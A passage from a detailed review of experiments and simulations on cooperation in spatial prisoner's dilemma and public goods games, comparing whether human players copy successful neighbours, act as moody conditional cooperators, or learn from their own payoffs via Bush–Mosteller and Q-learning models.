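In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) applied this test to an experiment in Madrid with 169 students on a 13×13 lattice, where everyone had eight neighbours. The game was a weak prisoner's dilemma that paid 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. The students saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs on a screen, where the two actions were labelled blue and yellow to avoid suggesting that one was nicer. They played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with reshuffled neighbours and 58 with a new set of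 fixed neighbours.

In both runs with fixed neighbours, more than 70 per cent of choices matched the best neighbour's action. Choices matched about as often after the test moved the players around, with no significant difference. In a final questionnaire, nobody said they had imitated the best neighbour.

In the same test on the 400 German students, however, choices matched the best neighbour's action slightly but significantly more often than in 10,000 random rearrangements (p = 0.001 for fixed neighbours and p = 0.028 for reshuffled ones). The students may therefore have copied a little. But rearranging the players also breaks any link between their choices and their neighbours' actions, so a reaction to those actions could also explain the excess.

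The Madrid experiment is also relevant to whether the German one ran long enough. Helbing and Yu had suggested running at least 60 rounds, because cooperation in their simulations began to recover after about 40, provided that players also played against themselves. The Madrid students did not play against themselves, and cooperation settled at roughly 20 per cent without recovering by the end of either run.

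### Moody conditional cooperation

After finding no clear sign of copying, Grujić and colleagues looked at how often the Madrid students cooperated after seeing a given number of neighbours cooperate. This depended strongly on what the student had just done. Students who had cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the second run, they were more likely than not to cooperate again when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Students who had defected seldom cooperated next, and were slightly less likely to do so when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern moody conditional cooperation, where "mood" refers to the player's own last action.

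Moody conditional cooperators need no information about payoffs, but they can look like Fermi players. After cooperating, a player with few cooperating neighbours has a low payoff and is likely to switch. After defecting, a player with many cooperating neighbours has a high payoff and is unlikely to switch. In both cases, players doing worse than their neighbours switch more often. Moody conditional cooperation could therefore also explain why the curves for cooperators and defectors both rise.

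An average over all players also hides large differences between them. In the first Madrid run, 125 of the 169 students were conditional cooperators. Another 41 were habitual defectors, who defected more than two thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did, and three were habitual cooperators, who cooperated that often. By the second run, there were 91 conditional cooperators, 69 habitual defectors and nine habitual cooperators.

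Grujić and colleagues considered whether the pattern might come from people who cooperate until they are disappointed and then defect for good. If so, players who had just cooperated should have cooperated again less often as the game went on, but they did so about as often in the last 20 rounds as in the first 20.

The German students showed the pattern too. In the 2012 paper's summary lines for their behaviour, the probability of cooperating after having cooperated rises from 0.20 with no cooperating neighbours to 0.55 when all four cooperate. After having defected, it falls from 0.22 to 0.14. These figures assume that the variable in the formula is the share of neighbours who cooperate, since a count would give probabilities above one. When Grujić and colleagues ignored a player's own last action, they found that cooperation did not depend on the number of cooperating neighbours.

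The two experiments gave different results when neighbours changed every round. In Madrid, cooperators reversed their response and cooperated less after seeing more cooperation. Grujić and colleagues took this as a sign that moody conditional cooperation is a form of reciprocity, which makes sense only towards people one will meet again. The German students behaved much the same whether their neighbours were fixed or not. Experience may explain the difference, because the Madrid students had already played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, while the German groups with changing neighbours were new to the game.

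*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) combined both data sets with a larger one from Zaragoza, using only games with fixed neighbours.

| Experiment | Players | Lattice | Neighbours | Rounds | T, R, P, S (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel, Cologne and Bonn | 240, in 15 groups | 4×4 | 4 | 25 | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
| Madrid | 169 | 13×13 | 8 | 47 | 10, 7, 0, 0 |
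| Zaragoza | 625 | 25×25 | 4 | 52 | 10, 7, 0, 0 |

Between 63 and 76 per cent of choices matched the best neighbour's action, and the results were similar after the players were moved to random places. All three data sets showed moody conditional cooperation. Grujić and colleagues concluded that there was no significant evidence for "imitate the best" or pairwise comparison, and used the phrase "payoff irrelevance" in the paper's subtitle.

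The data do not fully support that phrase. Players in all three experiments saw their neighbours' payoffs in every round, so the experiments did not test how players would behave without that information.

Grujić, Eke and Cabrales found that a player's own last action influenced their next one even without a lattice, in groups of two to five people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Actions from earlier rounds had no significant effect. Pairs behaved differently from larger groups, and their cooperation rose above 80 per cent after an initial decline.

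### Showing and hiding payoffs

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, hid earnings from some players to separate the effect of earnings from that of actions. They ran nine sessions in Brussels with 16 people each, mostly students, on the same kind of 4×4 lattice as in the German experiment. A cooperator earned 5 points from a cooperating neighbour and nothing from a defecting one, while a defector earned 6 points and 1 point respectively, with each point worth two euro cents. Participants did not know that the game would last 50 rounds.

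Everyone saw the payoff table and their neighbours' latest choices. The screen also showed how much each neighbour had earned in the round in five sessions, with 80 people, but not in the other four, with 64 people. If people compare payoffs, their choices should follow payoff differences more closely when those earnings are shown.

People who could not see their neighbours' earnings still had some idea of them. A cooperator could work out from the table that a defecting neighbour had earned at least 9 points, with 6 from the cooperator and at least 1 from each of the defector's three other neighbours. A cooperator with at most one cooperating neighbour earned no more than 5 points, so could be sure the defector had earned more. The cooperator could not tell how much more, because the defector could have earned anywhere from 9 to 24 points.

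Showing players the earnings seemed to make little difference. In both treatments, cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within roughly ten rounds. The distributions of cooperation among players and of total earnings did not differ significantly between the treatments.

The treatments did differ in when people switched. Grujić and Lenaerts fitted a logistic curve, which has the same shape as the Fermi curve, to the probability that a player changed action. They allowed its slope to depend on whether the player could see the neighbours' earnings. The coefficients they report give these probabilities:

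| Neighbours' payoff minus own, in points | Switches if earnings are hidden | Switches if earnings are shown |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

When payoffs were equal, seeing the earnings made no difference. When payoffs differed greatly, people who could see the earnings switched more often if they were behind and less often if they were ahead. This mostly meant that cooperators switched to defection more often and defectors were more likely to keep defecting.

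Switching rose with the payoff difference even when earnings were hidden. This slope must come from other things that correlate with payoffs, such as the neighbours' actions, a player's own low earnings or the greater persistence of defectors. It is about two fifths of the slope with visible earnings, and researchers who always showed payoffs would attribute all of it to payoff comparison. The remaining three fifths appear only when earnings are visible, and are the best evidence from these lattice experiments that people respond to what others earn.

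With visible earnings, the slope is 0.064 per point, which corresponds to K of about 16 points, or about three times the reward for mutual cooperation. The German experiment gives a similar ratio if its β is per euro. People seem to follow payoffs far more loosely than the players in most lattice simulations. They also switched only 29 per cent of the time when payoffs were equal, whereas the ordinary Fermi rule predicts 50 per cent at any K, so it would not fit their behaviour.

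The statistical evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest, because Grujić and Lenaerts treated each of the 7,200 choices as a separate data point. Each person made 50 of those choices, and the 16 people in a session influenced one another. Only the nine sessions were fully independent, five of one kind and four of the other, so one or two unusual groups could have affected the comparison considerably.

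A second regression in the paper illustrates the problem. In it, people who could see earnings cooperated significantly less than those who could not, at about 33 per cent compared with 40 per cent midway through the game. But the tests that counted each player once showed no significant difference in cooperation.

The response to visible earnings also may not have been copying. Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that a large payoff gap might simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. The display may also have helped people understand the game. With these payoffs, defecting earns a player 4 points more than cooperating, whatever the neighbours do. Someone who sees defectors earning more may realise this and defect for that reason, which would be introspection prompted by other people's results. To distinguish this from copying, an experimenter would need a game in which a neighbour's successful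 action is a poor choice for the player who copies it.

Moody conditional cooperation appeared in both treatments, and a player's own last action mattered much more than any information on the screen. In a further regression, having cooperated in the previous round raised the probability of cooperating by 35 percentage points. Each cooperating neighbour raised it by 2.7 points, or 11 if all four cooperated, and showing the earnings lowered it by 3.8 points.

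An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) found no effect of payoff information. Grujić and Lenaerts attribute the different result to that experiment's design. One group saw each neighbour's payoff and the other saw the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, so both groups could compare how well the two actions had done.

### Learning from one's own payoff

Later work adds a third explanation, that people learn from their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested it with 616 people in Lausanne, who played nine rounds of a public goods game in 154 groups of four. Each person could contribute up to 20 units, and the enhancement factor was 1.6. After each round, some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only their groupmates' contributions, some saw both and some saw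 neither.

Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent of the maximum among people who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent among those who saw only contributions. They also fell faster among people who saw both than among those who saw only contributions, although anyone who understood the rules could have calculated their earnings from the contributions. Seeing contributions did not make the decline significantly faster than seeing nothing.

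Many participants did not understand the game. Before the main rounds, everyone played once with computers that chose at random, so contributing could not help anyone. Still, 82 per cent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of the maximum. At the end, only a quarter of participants knew that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what others contribute. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that contributions fall mainly because confused but self-interested people gradually learn that contributing does not pay.

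This is evidence for trial-and-error learning, and the statistics are more reliable than in the Brussels experiment because the main comparison treats each group as one unit. The result also weakens the case for conditional cooperation, at least as an explanation of why contributions decline. Individuals may still respond to their groupmates, since responses in opposite directions can leave the average decline much the same.

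Participants in the Lausanne experiment did not see what their groupmates earned, so it did not directly test whether people copy higher earners. Some groups did see each member's contribution. Players in those groups could have worked out whom to copy, because everyone receives the same share of the pot and the person who contributes least always earns most. The conclusion that people's own earnings drive the decline held both for these groups and for groups that saw only the average contribution.

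Other recent evidence suggests that people are interested in those who succeed. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest letting participants choose which information to see, and cite a 2021 experiment by Burton-Chellew and D'Amico. According to its title, the experiment found "a preference to learn from successful rather than common behaviours". This agrees with the Brussels result that people respond to their neighbours' earnings when they can see them, and suggests that people may look for this information when they can choose.

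## Simulations that try to reproduce human play

Another way to compare copying with learning is to simulate both and see which population behaves like the people in the experiments. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, did this with seven update rules, including the Fermi rule and a form of reinforcement learning. They looked for a rule that matched the Madrid and Zaragoza experiments in three respects: moody conditional cooperation persisted with stable parameters, the level of cooperation was realistic, and the network did not affect that level.

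### Players with three parameters

Every simulated player is a moody conditional cooperator with parameters q, p and r. After defecting, it cooperates with probability q. After cooperating, it cooperates again with probability px + r, where x is the share of its neighbours who cooperated in the last round. For example, if p = 0.4, r = 0.3 and half of its neighbours cooperated, a player who cooperated in the last round does so again with probability 0.5.

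The populations had 1,000 players with about ten neighbours each, and all players started with random parameters. They played a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5 on a lattice, on a scale-free network, and on a random network that the program rewired after every round to imitate a well-mixed population. After each round, the update rule could change a player's parameters.

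| Update rule | How a player changes its parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Copies a random neighbour only if that neighbour earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference | Often full defection, but cooperators can survive around hubs |
| Fermi | Copies a random neighbour with the Fermi probability | Full defection at high β, drift at low β |
| Death-birth | Copies a neighbour or keeps its own parameters, with probabilities that rise with payoff | Cooperation survives on lattices and around hubs |
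| Imitate the best | Copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more | Cooperation survives on lattices and around hubs |
| Voter model | Copies a random neighbour and ignores payoffs | Cooperation stays near its starting level |
| Best response | Works out which action would have earned more against its neighbours' last choices, and moves a small step towards it | Full defection on every network |
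| Reinforcement learning | Compares its own payoff with an aspiration level | About 30 per cent cooperation on every network, at an intermediate aspiration |

A Fermi player in this model copies all three of its role model's parameters, not just an action. Participants in an experiment could not do this, because they saw their neighbours' choices but not the probabilities behind them.

A player's parameters affect its payoff in a given round only through the action it takes. Defectors usually earn more, so copying spreads the parameters of players who have just defected, and q falls towards zero. A player with q = 0 never cooperates again once it has defected. Selection is strong even at β = 0.5, the value in the published graphs, because players add up their payoffs from about ten games. If a cooperator and a defector each have ten neighbours, and the same number of neighbours cooperate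 with each, the defector earns 5 points more and the cooperator copies it with probability 0.92. Under proportional imitation, that probability is 0.25.

Copying also cannot create new parameter values. One set of parameters usually took over in each run, but the set differed between runs, so there was no stable distribution to compare with human data. Cimini and Sánchez therefore repeated the simulations with small random mutations. Reinforcement learning was still the only rule that matched the experiments in all three respects.

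### Learning from an aspiration level

The learning rule descends from a model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in 1955. A Bush–Mosteller learner directly changes the probability of repeating its last action, depending on whether the result was satisfactory. Unlike a Q-learner, it does not estimate what each action is worth. In Cimini and Sánchez's version, a player does the following after each round.

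1. It divides its total payoff by its number of neighbours and subtracts its aspiration level, A.
2. It divides the result by the largest possible difference between A and any of the payoffs T, R, P and S. This gives the stimulus s, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. If s is positive, it becomes more likely to make the same choice again in the same mood, and if s is negative, less likely. It adjusts q if it had defected in the round before, and p and r if it had cooperated.

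For a player that has just cooperated after defecting, the adjustment is

q → q + λs(1 − q) if s > 0

q → q + λsq if s < 0

where λ is the learning rate. The factors 1 − q and q keep the probability between 0 and 1. If the player has instead defected again, the same kind of adjustment moves q in the opposite direction.

Suppose A = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and q = 0.4, and three of the player's ten neighbours cooperate. If the player cooperates, it earns 3 × 1 − 7 × 0.5 = −0.5, or −0.05 per neighbour. The stimulus is −0.55, and q falls to 0.378. If the player defects, it earns 0.45 per neighbour and the stimulus is −0.05. Defecting is also slightly unsatisfactory, so q rises to 0.403. These small changes accumulate over many rounds, whereas the aspiration dynamics in the ceiling proof have no such memory.

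With A = 0.5, midway between P and R, cooperation settled at about 30 per cent on every network. Whatever their starting distribution, the parameters gathered around the same values, which were compatible with those fitted to the experiments. Cooperation settles near this level because of the payoffs. A defector is satisfied if more than a third of its neighbours cooperate, and a cooperator if more than two thirds do. When about half the population cooperates, cooperators are dissatisfied and defectors are satisfied, so both become more likely to defect. When cooperation falls below a third, defectors become dissatisfied too and become more likely to cooperate. If one ignores chance differences between players, the two effects cancel at about 28 per cent cooperation.

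Cimini and Sánchez also tried other aspiration levels.

| Aspiration level | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| −0.25, between S and P | None in the well-mixed population, but it can survive on fixed networks |
| 0.5, between P and R | About 30% |
| 1.25, between R and T | About 50% |
| Starts at 0.5 and follows the player's own payoffs | About 20% |

At A = 1.25, players find even mutual cooperation unsatisfactory, but mutual defection is much worse, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting. At A = 0.5, adding players who always defect lowered cooperation, even though the learners' parameters stayed the same. With 20 per cent permanent defectors, cooperation was 25 per cent, and with 40 per cent it was 20 per cent.

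Cimini and Sánchez concluded that human behaviour in these games arises mostly from learning. They wrote that many of the update rules common in theoretical work "simply do not apply to the behavior of human subjects".

### Moody conditional cooperation as an assumption

This conclusion is stronger than the simulations justify, because every player was a moody conditional cooperator from the start. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) object in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* that, with this setup, the model shows moody conditional cooperation whenever any cooperation survives.

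Their objection follows from the update formulas. A learner always adjusts p and r together and in the same way, and each adjustment multiplies the gap between them by 1 − λ|s|. The two parameters therefore converge, and the probability of cooperating again becomes r(1 + x). After cooperating, a player is then twice as likely to cooperate again when all of its neighbours cooperated as when none did. Learning still changes how often players cooperate, but the formulas fix this ratio whatever the payoffs of the game. The learner even adjusts p after rounds in which x was zero and p had no influence on its choice.

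The aspiration level, A, is also a free parameter. Cooperation ranged from zero to about 50 per cent depending on A, and the experiments did not measure what payoff would have satisfied the participants. Adaptive aspirations partly solve this problem. Players' average aspirations stayed between P and R without the modeller fixing them there, and cooperation was still realistic.

### Learning without a conditional rule

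Ezaki and colleagues removed the conditional rule. Their players have a single probability of cooperating and no information about their neighbours' choices. A player's stimulus is tanh[β(payoff per neighbour − A)], where β is the stimulus's sensitivity to payoffs, not the selection intensity of the Fermi rule. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and 100 players on a square lattice played 25 rounds. In each round, each player had a 0.2 probability of doing the opposite of what it intended.

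Moody conditional cooperation appeared anyway, because cooperating neighbours raise a player's payoff. Suppose a player intends to cooperate with probability 0.5, with A = 0.5 and β = 0.4. If it cooperates and all four neighbours do too, it earns 3 per neighbour and cooperates in the next round with probability 0.73, allowing for errors. If none of them cooperate, it earns nothing and that probability is 0.44. If it defects, every outcome is satisfactory, and defection is more rewarding when more neighbours cooperate. Its probability of cooperating in the next round is therefore 0.44 if no neighbours cooperated and 0.22 if all four did. The player appears to reciprocate after cooperating and to be moody after defecting, although it responds only to its own payoff.

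This result is better evidence that learning can produce the human pattern, but it depends on a different aspiration level. The pattern appeared when A was between S and P. With A = 2, between P and R, players who had no cooperating neighbours were more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, the opposite of what the experiments found. Cimini and Sánchez had rejected aspirations below P as "questionable" and obtained their best match with A between P and R. Ezaki and colleagues still needed A below P when they tried a stimulus similar to Cimini and Sánchez's. In both models people learn from their own payoffs, but the models differ in which payoffs satisfy them.

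### Copying with frequent random choices

A noisy form of copying can also match some of the human results. In their 2012 reanalysis of the German experiment, Grujić and colleagues simulated players who copied according to a Fermi curve and sometimes switched at random. They fitted both the curve and the rate of random switching to the students' choices. Cooperation reached the same level whether neighbours were fixed or changed every round, even on lattices much larger than the one in the experiment.

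"Imitate the best" with random choices mixed in reproduced the students' level of cooperation well. The highest-earning neighbour almost always defects, so nearly all the cooperation in this simulation came from random choices. These choices also break up clusters of cooperators, so the lattice no longer helped cooperation. A realistic level of cooperation and the absence of a network effect therefore do not rule out copying. The mutations in Cimini and Sánchez's model slightly changed players' parameters instead of making them choose at random.

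### When networks matter to learners

The network can also affect how much learners cooperate. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, placed 100 Bush–Mosteller learners on a ring and compared fixed neighbours with neighbours who changed every round. With two neighbours per player and a benefit six times the cost of cooperating (b/c = 6), fixed neighbours led to more cooperation. At b/c = 2, fixing the neighbours made little difference, and at b/c = 6 the effect shrank as players had more neighbours.

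This agrees with a 2014 experiment by David Rand and colleagues, in which a fixed network helped people cooperate if b/c exceeded the number of neighbours. In Cimini and Sánchez's game, cooperating effectively meant giving up 0.5 to give someone 1.5, so b/c was 3. Players had about ten neighbours, so even the 2014 experiment would suggest no network effect.

*Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* makes the same objection to most of the experiments that found no effect. However, Grujić and Lenaerts point out that the Zaragoza experiment met the condition and still had little cooperation. They chose the payoffs in their own Brussels experiment to meet it too, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours. They expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation but observed much less. They had no groups with changing neighbours, so their experiment tests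 the predicted level of cooperation but not the effect of the network.

### Fitting models to individual choices

Matching averages is a weak test, since several mechanisms can produce the same average. A stricter test is to predict each person's next choice. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* with 200 students in Japan, who played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Half of the students kept the same partners throughout each game, and the other half changed partners every round.

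Two of the four fitted models, conditional cooperation and moody conditional cooperation, use only what happened in the previous round. The other two are the Bush–Mosteller model and the Roth–Erev model, in which a player keeps a score for each action and updates it with the payoffs received. The table shows the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter. Lower values are better, and only values in the same column are comparable.

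| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, same partners | Prisoner's dilemma, new partners | Public goods, same partners | Public goods, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 2,279 | 1,316 | 757 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 2,037 | 1,869 | 715 | −160 |
| Bush–Mosteller | 1,901 | 1,522 | 820 | −218 |
| Roth–Erev | 1,899 | 1,611 | 745 | −222 |

A learning model fitted best in three of the four cases, and moody conditional cooperation fitted best in the public goods game with fixed partners. Some of the learning models' advantage may come from their longer memory. Each fit used one set of parameters for 100 people, but a learning model also carries forward each person's past choices and payoffs. Its predictions can therefore differ between a habitual cooperator and a habitual defector even if neither is learning.

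The fitted aspiration levels support the same conclusion. They were below the lowest possible payoff, so in the Bush–Mosteller model every outcome was satisfactory and players became more likely to repeat whatever they had chosen. In the simulations of Ezaki and colleagues, moody conditional cooperation mostly disappeared at such low aspirations. Unlike earlier participants, however, the Japanese students in fixed groups cooperated more when others had cooperated, even if they themselves had just defected. Simulations with the fitted learning models reproduced this pattern.

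Horita and colleagues' results favour learning over simple conditional cooperation. However, they did not fit the Fermi rule or any other copying rule, although the students saw what everyone in their group had earned. The results therefore do not show whether learning fits the students' play better than copying does.

A much larger data set suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning also misses part of human behaviour. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games*, analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They grouped people whose contributions followed similar paths, even if the rises and falls came in different rounds. They used inverse Q-learning, which estimates what people find rewarding from their choices instead of assuming that the reward is money. Their version lets a person switch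 between a cooperative and a defecting intention.

About 21 per cent of participants were "Switchers", who often reversed their intentions. Hausladen and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning does not explain such sharp reversals, because even a fast learner adapts continuously. These data cannot show whether the Switchers were copying higher earners, since participants saw only the average contribution of the others in their group.

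## A public goods game played by Q-learners and by copiers

The learning models fitted to human play adjust a player's choices based on the payoffs it has already received. Q-learning, another form of reinforcement learning, also factors in what a choice may lead to later. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues simulated Q-learners in the lattice public goods game, with copiers under the Fermi rule as the baseline. The learners began to cooperate at a much lower enhancement factor than the copiers.

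The players occupy a 100×100 square lattice with opposite edges joined. Each player forms a group of five with its four neighbours and learns only from the payoff of that group.

### How a Q-learner chooses and learns

A Q-learner chooses an action based on its state, which is what it perceives of its surroundings. Here, the state is whether cooperators outnumbered, equalled or trailed defectors among its four neighbours in the last round. With three states and two actions, each Q-learner has a table of six values, which start as random numbers between 0 and 1. Each value, Q(s, a), estimates the total payoff from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, with later payoffs counting for less.

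In every round, all players go through these steps together:

1. With probability ε = 0.01, the player picks an action at random. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher value in its current state.
2. It receives a payoff π and observes its new state, s′.
3. It revises the value of the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) → (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

The last term, max Q(s′, a′), is the higher of the two values in the new state. The learning rate α, here 0.1, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. Here γ is 0.9, so a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10 in total.

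Suppose that r = 3.32 and that cooperators trail defectors around a player. In this state the player values cooperation at 0.5 and defection at 0.6, so it would normally defect, but this time it cooperates by random choice. One neighbour also cooperates. The two contributions return 2 × 3.32/5 = 1.328 to each member of the group, and the player nets 0.328. Cooperators still trail, so the best next value is 0.6. The new value of cooperation is

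0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.328 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.537

If the player had defected, it would have earned 0.664, and the value of defection would have risen from 0.6 to 0.660. Each round changes only the value of the action the player took, because the player does not calculate what the other action would have earned.

### The thresholds

Zheng and colleagues report these cooperation thresholds:

| Players | Updating | r_c |
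|---|---|---|
| Copiers, K = 0.1 | One at a time | 4.59 |
| Copiers | All together | 4.80 |
| Q-learners | All together | 3.29 |
| Q-learners who may opt out | All together | 2.02 |

The value of 4.59 is close to earlier results for copiers who count the payoff from one group. The learners all update at the same time, so 4.80 is the better comparison. The gap between copying and learning then grows from 1.30 to 1.51.

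The threshold means something slightly different for Q-learners than for copiers. Among copiers, cooperators die out for good below the threshold. Q-learners keep making 1 per cent of their choices at random, so at least about 0.5 per cent of them cooperate at any r. Their threshold is the value of r at which cooperation rises noticeably above that level.

Just above the copiers' threshold, at r = 4.60, about 13 per cent of copiers cooperate, in clusters that constantly change shape. Just above the learners' threshold, at r = 3.32, cooperating learners are scattered across the lattice with no visible clusters. The learners' cooperation rate stays near one half for a while, then declines and levels off, whereas cooperation among copiers typically falls and then recovers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the learners do not rely on network reciprocity.

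### Why learners cooperate among defectors

The table shows what a player earns at r = 3.32.

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −0.336 | 0.328 | 0.992 | 1.656 | 2.320 |
| Player defects | 0 | 0.664 | 1.328 | 1.992 | 2.656 |

Defecting earns a player 0.336 more than cooperating in the current round, whatever the neighbours do. But each additional cooperating neighbour adds 0.664 to the player's payoff, about twice what the player gives up by cooperating. A player whose cooperation led a neighbour to cooperate would therefore gain in the long run.

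Zheng and colleagues base their explanation on the state in which cooperators are outnumbered, where a player has either one cooperating neighbour or none. A player with none cannot earn more than zero, but a player with one earns something even if it cooperates. Defecting then earns more immediately but, they argue, pushes the neighbourhood back towards full defection. Cooperating may instead lead to a state with as many cooperators as defectors, where both actions earn more. In one typical player they followed, the action with the higher value in this outnumbered state kept changing. Defection had the higher value most of the time, but cooperation had it more often when r rose to 3.4.

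This explanation requires neighbours to respond to a player's choice, because the player's state depends only on what its neighbours do. With γ = 0.9, one more cooperating neighbour in the next round is worth 0.9 × 0.664 = 0.60 now. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if it raises the expected number of cooperating neighbours in the next round by at least 0.56, or by less if the effect lasts longer. But neighbours often cannot respond directly. If a neighbour's other three neighbours all defect, cooperators are outnumbered among its neighbours whether or not the player cooperates, so its state stays the same. The player's choice changes the neighbour's state only if one or two of those other three cooperate.

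The update formula could also produce cooperation without any player responding to others. A learner revises only the value of the action it takes, so the other value can be out of date. Suppose a player values defection at 0.5 and cooperation at 0.45, and all its neighbours keep defecting. Each round of defection earns nothing and multiplies the value of defection by 0.99. After 11 rounds this value has fallen to 0.448, so the player cooperates. It loses 0.336, which lowers the value of cooperation to 0.412, and it goes back to defecting. Such switches would become rarer as both values approached zero, but payoffs from neighbours who happen to cooperate could raise the values again. This may partly explain why the two values keep crossing.

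The cooperators may also be less evenly scattered than they look. Zheng and colleagues report that cooperators eventually earn more on average than defectors. At r = 3.32, this requires cooperators to have, on average, at least 0.51 more cooperating neighbours than defectors have. If the cooperators were placed at random, both types would have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average, and defectors would earn 0.336 more. Some cooperators must therefore be next to each other, perhaps in pairs or small groups that last only a few rounds. Counting the pairs of neighbouring cooperators would show how strongly they cluster.

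Zheng and colleagues also state that cooperation arises mostly in the state where cooperators trail. (One figure caption gives the opposite state's label, but the definition beside it agrees with the text.) Learners are not necessarily most willing to cooperate in that state, because it is by far the most common one when cooperators are rare. If 10 per cent of players cooperate at random, 95 per cent of players have at most one cooperating neighbour.

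Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, found the opposite tendency in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1. Each learner could see exactly how many of its neighbours had cooperated, and the more that had, the more it valued cooperation above defection. Neighbourhoods full of cooperators were rare, however, so this added little to the overall level of cooperation. Averaged over all players, defection had the higher value in every state the researchers examined for three and four neighbours. The different game or the more detailed states could explain the disagreement with the 2024 study.

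### The option to stay out

In the voluntary public goods game, a player may also opt out as a "loner" and receive a fixed income of 1. With this option, Q-learners start to cooperate at r = 2.02, but the payoffs alone make a threshold near 2 likely, because each member of a fully cooperative group earns r − 1, which exceeds the loner's income only when r is above 2.

Zheng and colleagues did not give copiers the option to stay out, but Szabó and Hauert had done so in 2002 and found that cooperators survived once r exceeded 2. The option therefore lowers the threshold even more for copiers than for learners, so the value of 2.02 is not evidence that learners cooperate more readily. The two games differ slightly when all of a player's neighbours opt out. In the 2002 version the player receives the loner's income, whereas in the 2024 version a cooperator keeps its whole multiplied contribution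 and earns r − 1, so cooperating among loners earns more than opting out once r exceeds 2.

Above the threshold, defectors replace cooperators among copiers, loners replace defectors, and cooperators replace loners. The three strategies move across the lattice in waves until r reaches about 4.60, where loners disappear. Zheng and colleagues saw no such waves among learners. Loners survived up to r = 5, and the share of defectors never exceeded about 20 per cent.

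Between r = 2.13 and 2.50, raising r reduced cooperation among learners. According to Zheng and colleagues, players in this range waver between defecting and opting out, which makes their neighbours' future choices hard to predict. Weighting the future heavily then helps less, and an intermediate γ gives the most cooperation. The range appears to end at 2.50 because two payoffs overtake the loner's income at exactly that value. In a full group of five, a cooperator earns 4r/5 − 1 when there is one defector, and a defector earns 2r/5 when there are two cooperators.

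### What else differs between the models

Replacing the Fermi rule with Q-learning changes several features of the model at once. The table lists these differences for the game in which players cannot stay out, and simulations that would help separate their effects.

| Feature | Copiers | Q-learners | Control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about actions | One neighbour's strategy | Whether cooperators lead, tie or trail among all four neighbours | Learners with a single state, or copiers whose strategies respond to the same three states |
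| Random choices | None | 1% of choices | Copiers who also make 1% of their choices at random |
| Foresight | None | γ = 0.9 | Learners with γ = 0 |
| Timing | One at a time | All together | Copiers who update together |
| Payoffs used | Their own and a neighbour's | Their own | Introspective players |

Zheng and colleagues obtained the threshold of 4.80 in their control for timing. They also varied α and γ for learners at r = 3.32 and found that cooperation emerged only when α was small and γ was large, so learners with little foresight did no better than copiers at this r. Ku and colleagues likewise found negligible cooperation at γ = 0.7 and below, whatever the number of neighbours. Foresight thus appears necessary for cooperation in both models, but these runs do not show whether it would be enough without information about neighbours.

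A copier in the baseline always cooperates or always defects until it next switches, while a learner can respond differently in each of its three states. Copiers could instead use the eight possible sets of responses as strategies and copy them from one another under the Fermi rule. If their threshold also fell to about 3.3, the ability to respond to neighbours would explain the result without learning.

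Modellers can add exploration to the baseline through random mutation, as *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) does on a lattice with eight strategies. But a mutation lasts until the player's next switch, while a Q-learner's random choice lasts one round. A copier that occasionally takes a random action without changing its strategy would be a closer match.

Introspection would be a useful second baseline here too. An introspective player changes its payoff by r/5 − 1 when it contributes. With the Fermi curve and K = 0.1, it cooperates 3 per cent of the time at r = 3.32, 12 per cent at r = 4 and 27 per cent at r = 4.5. Copying cooperators die out at all three values. Cooperation below the copiers' threshold therefore does not by itself show foresight, and a modeller needs to compare the level of cooperation with that of introspective players.

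### How much the learners can see

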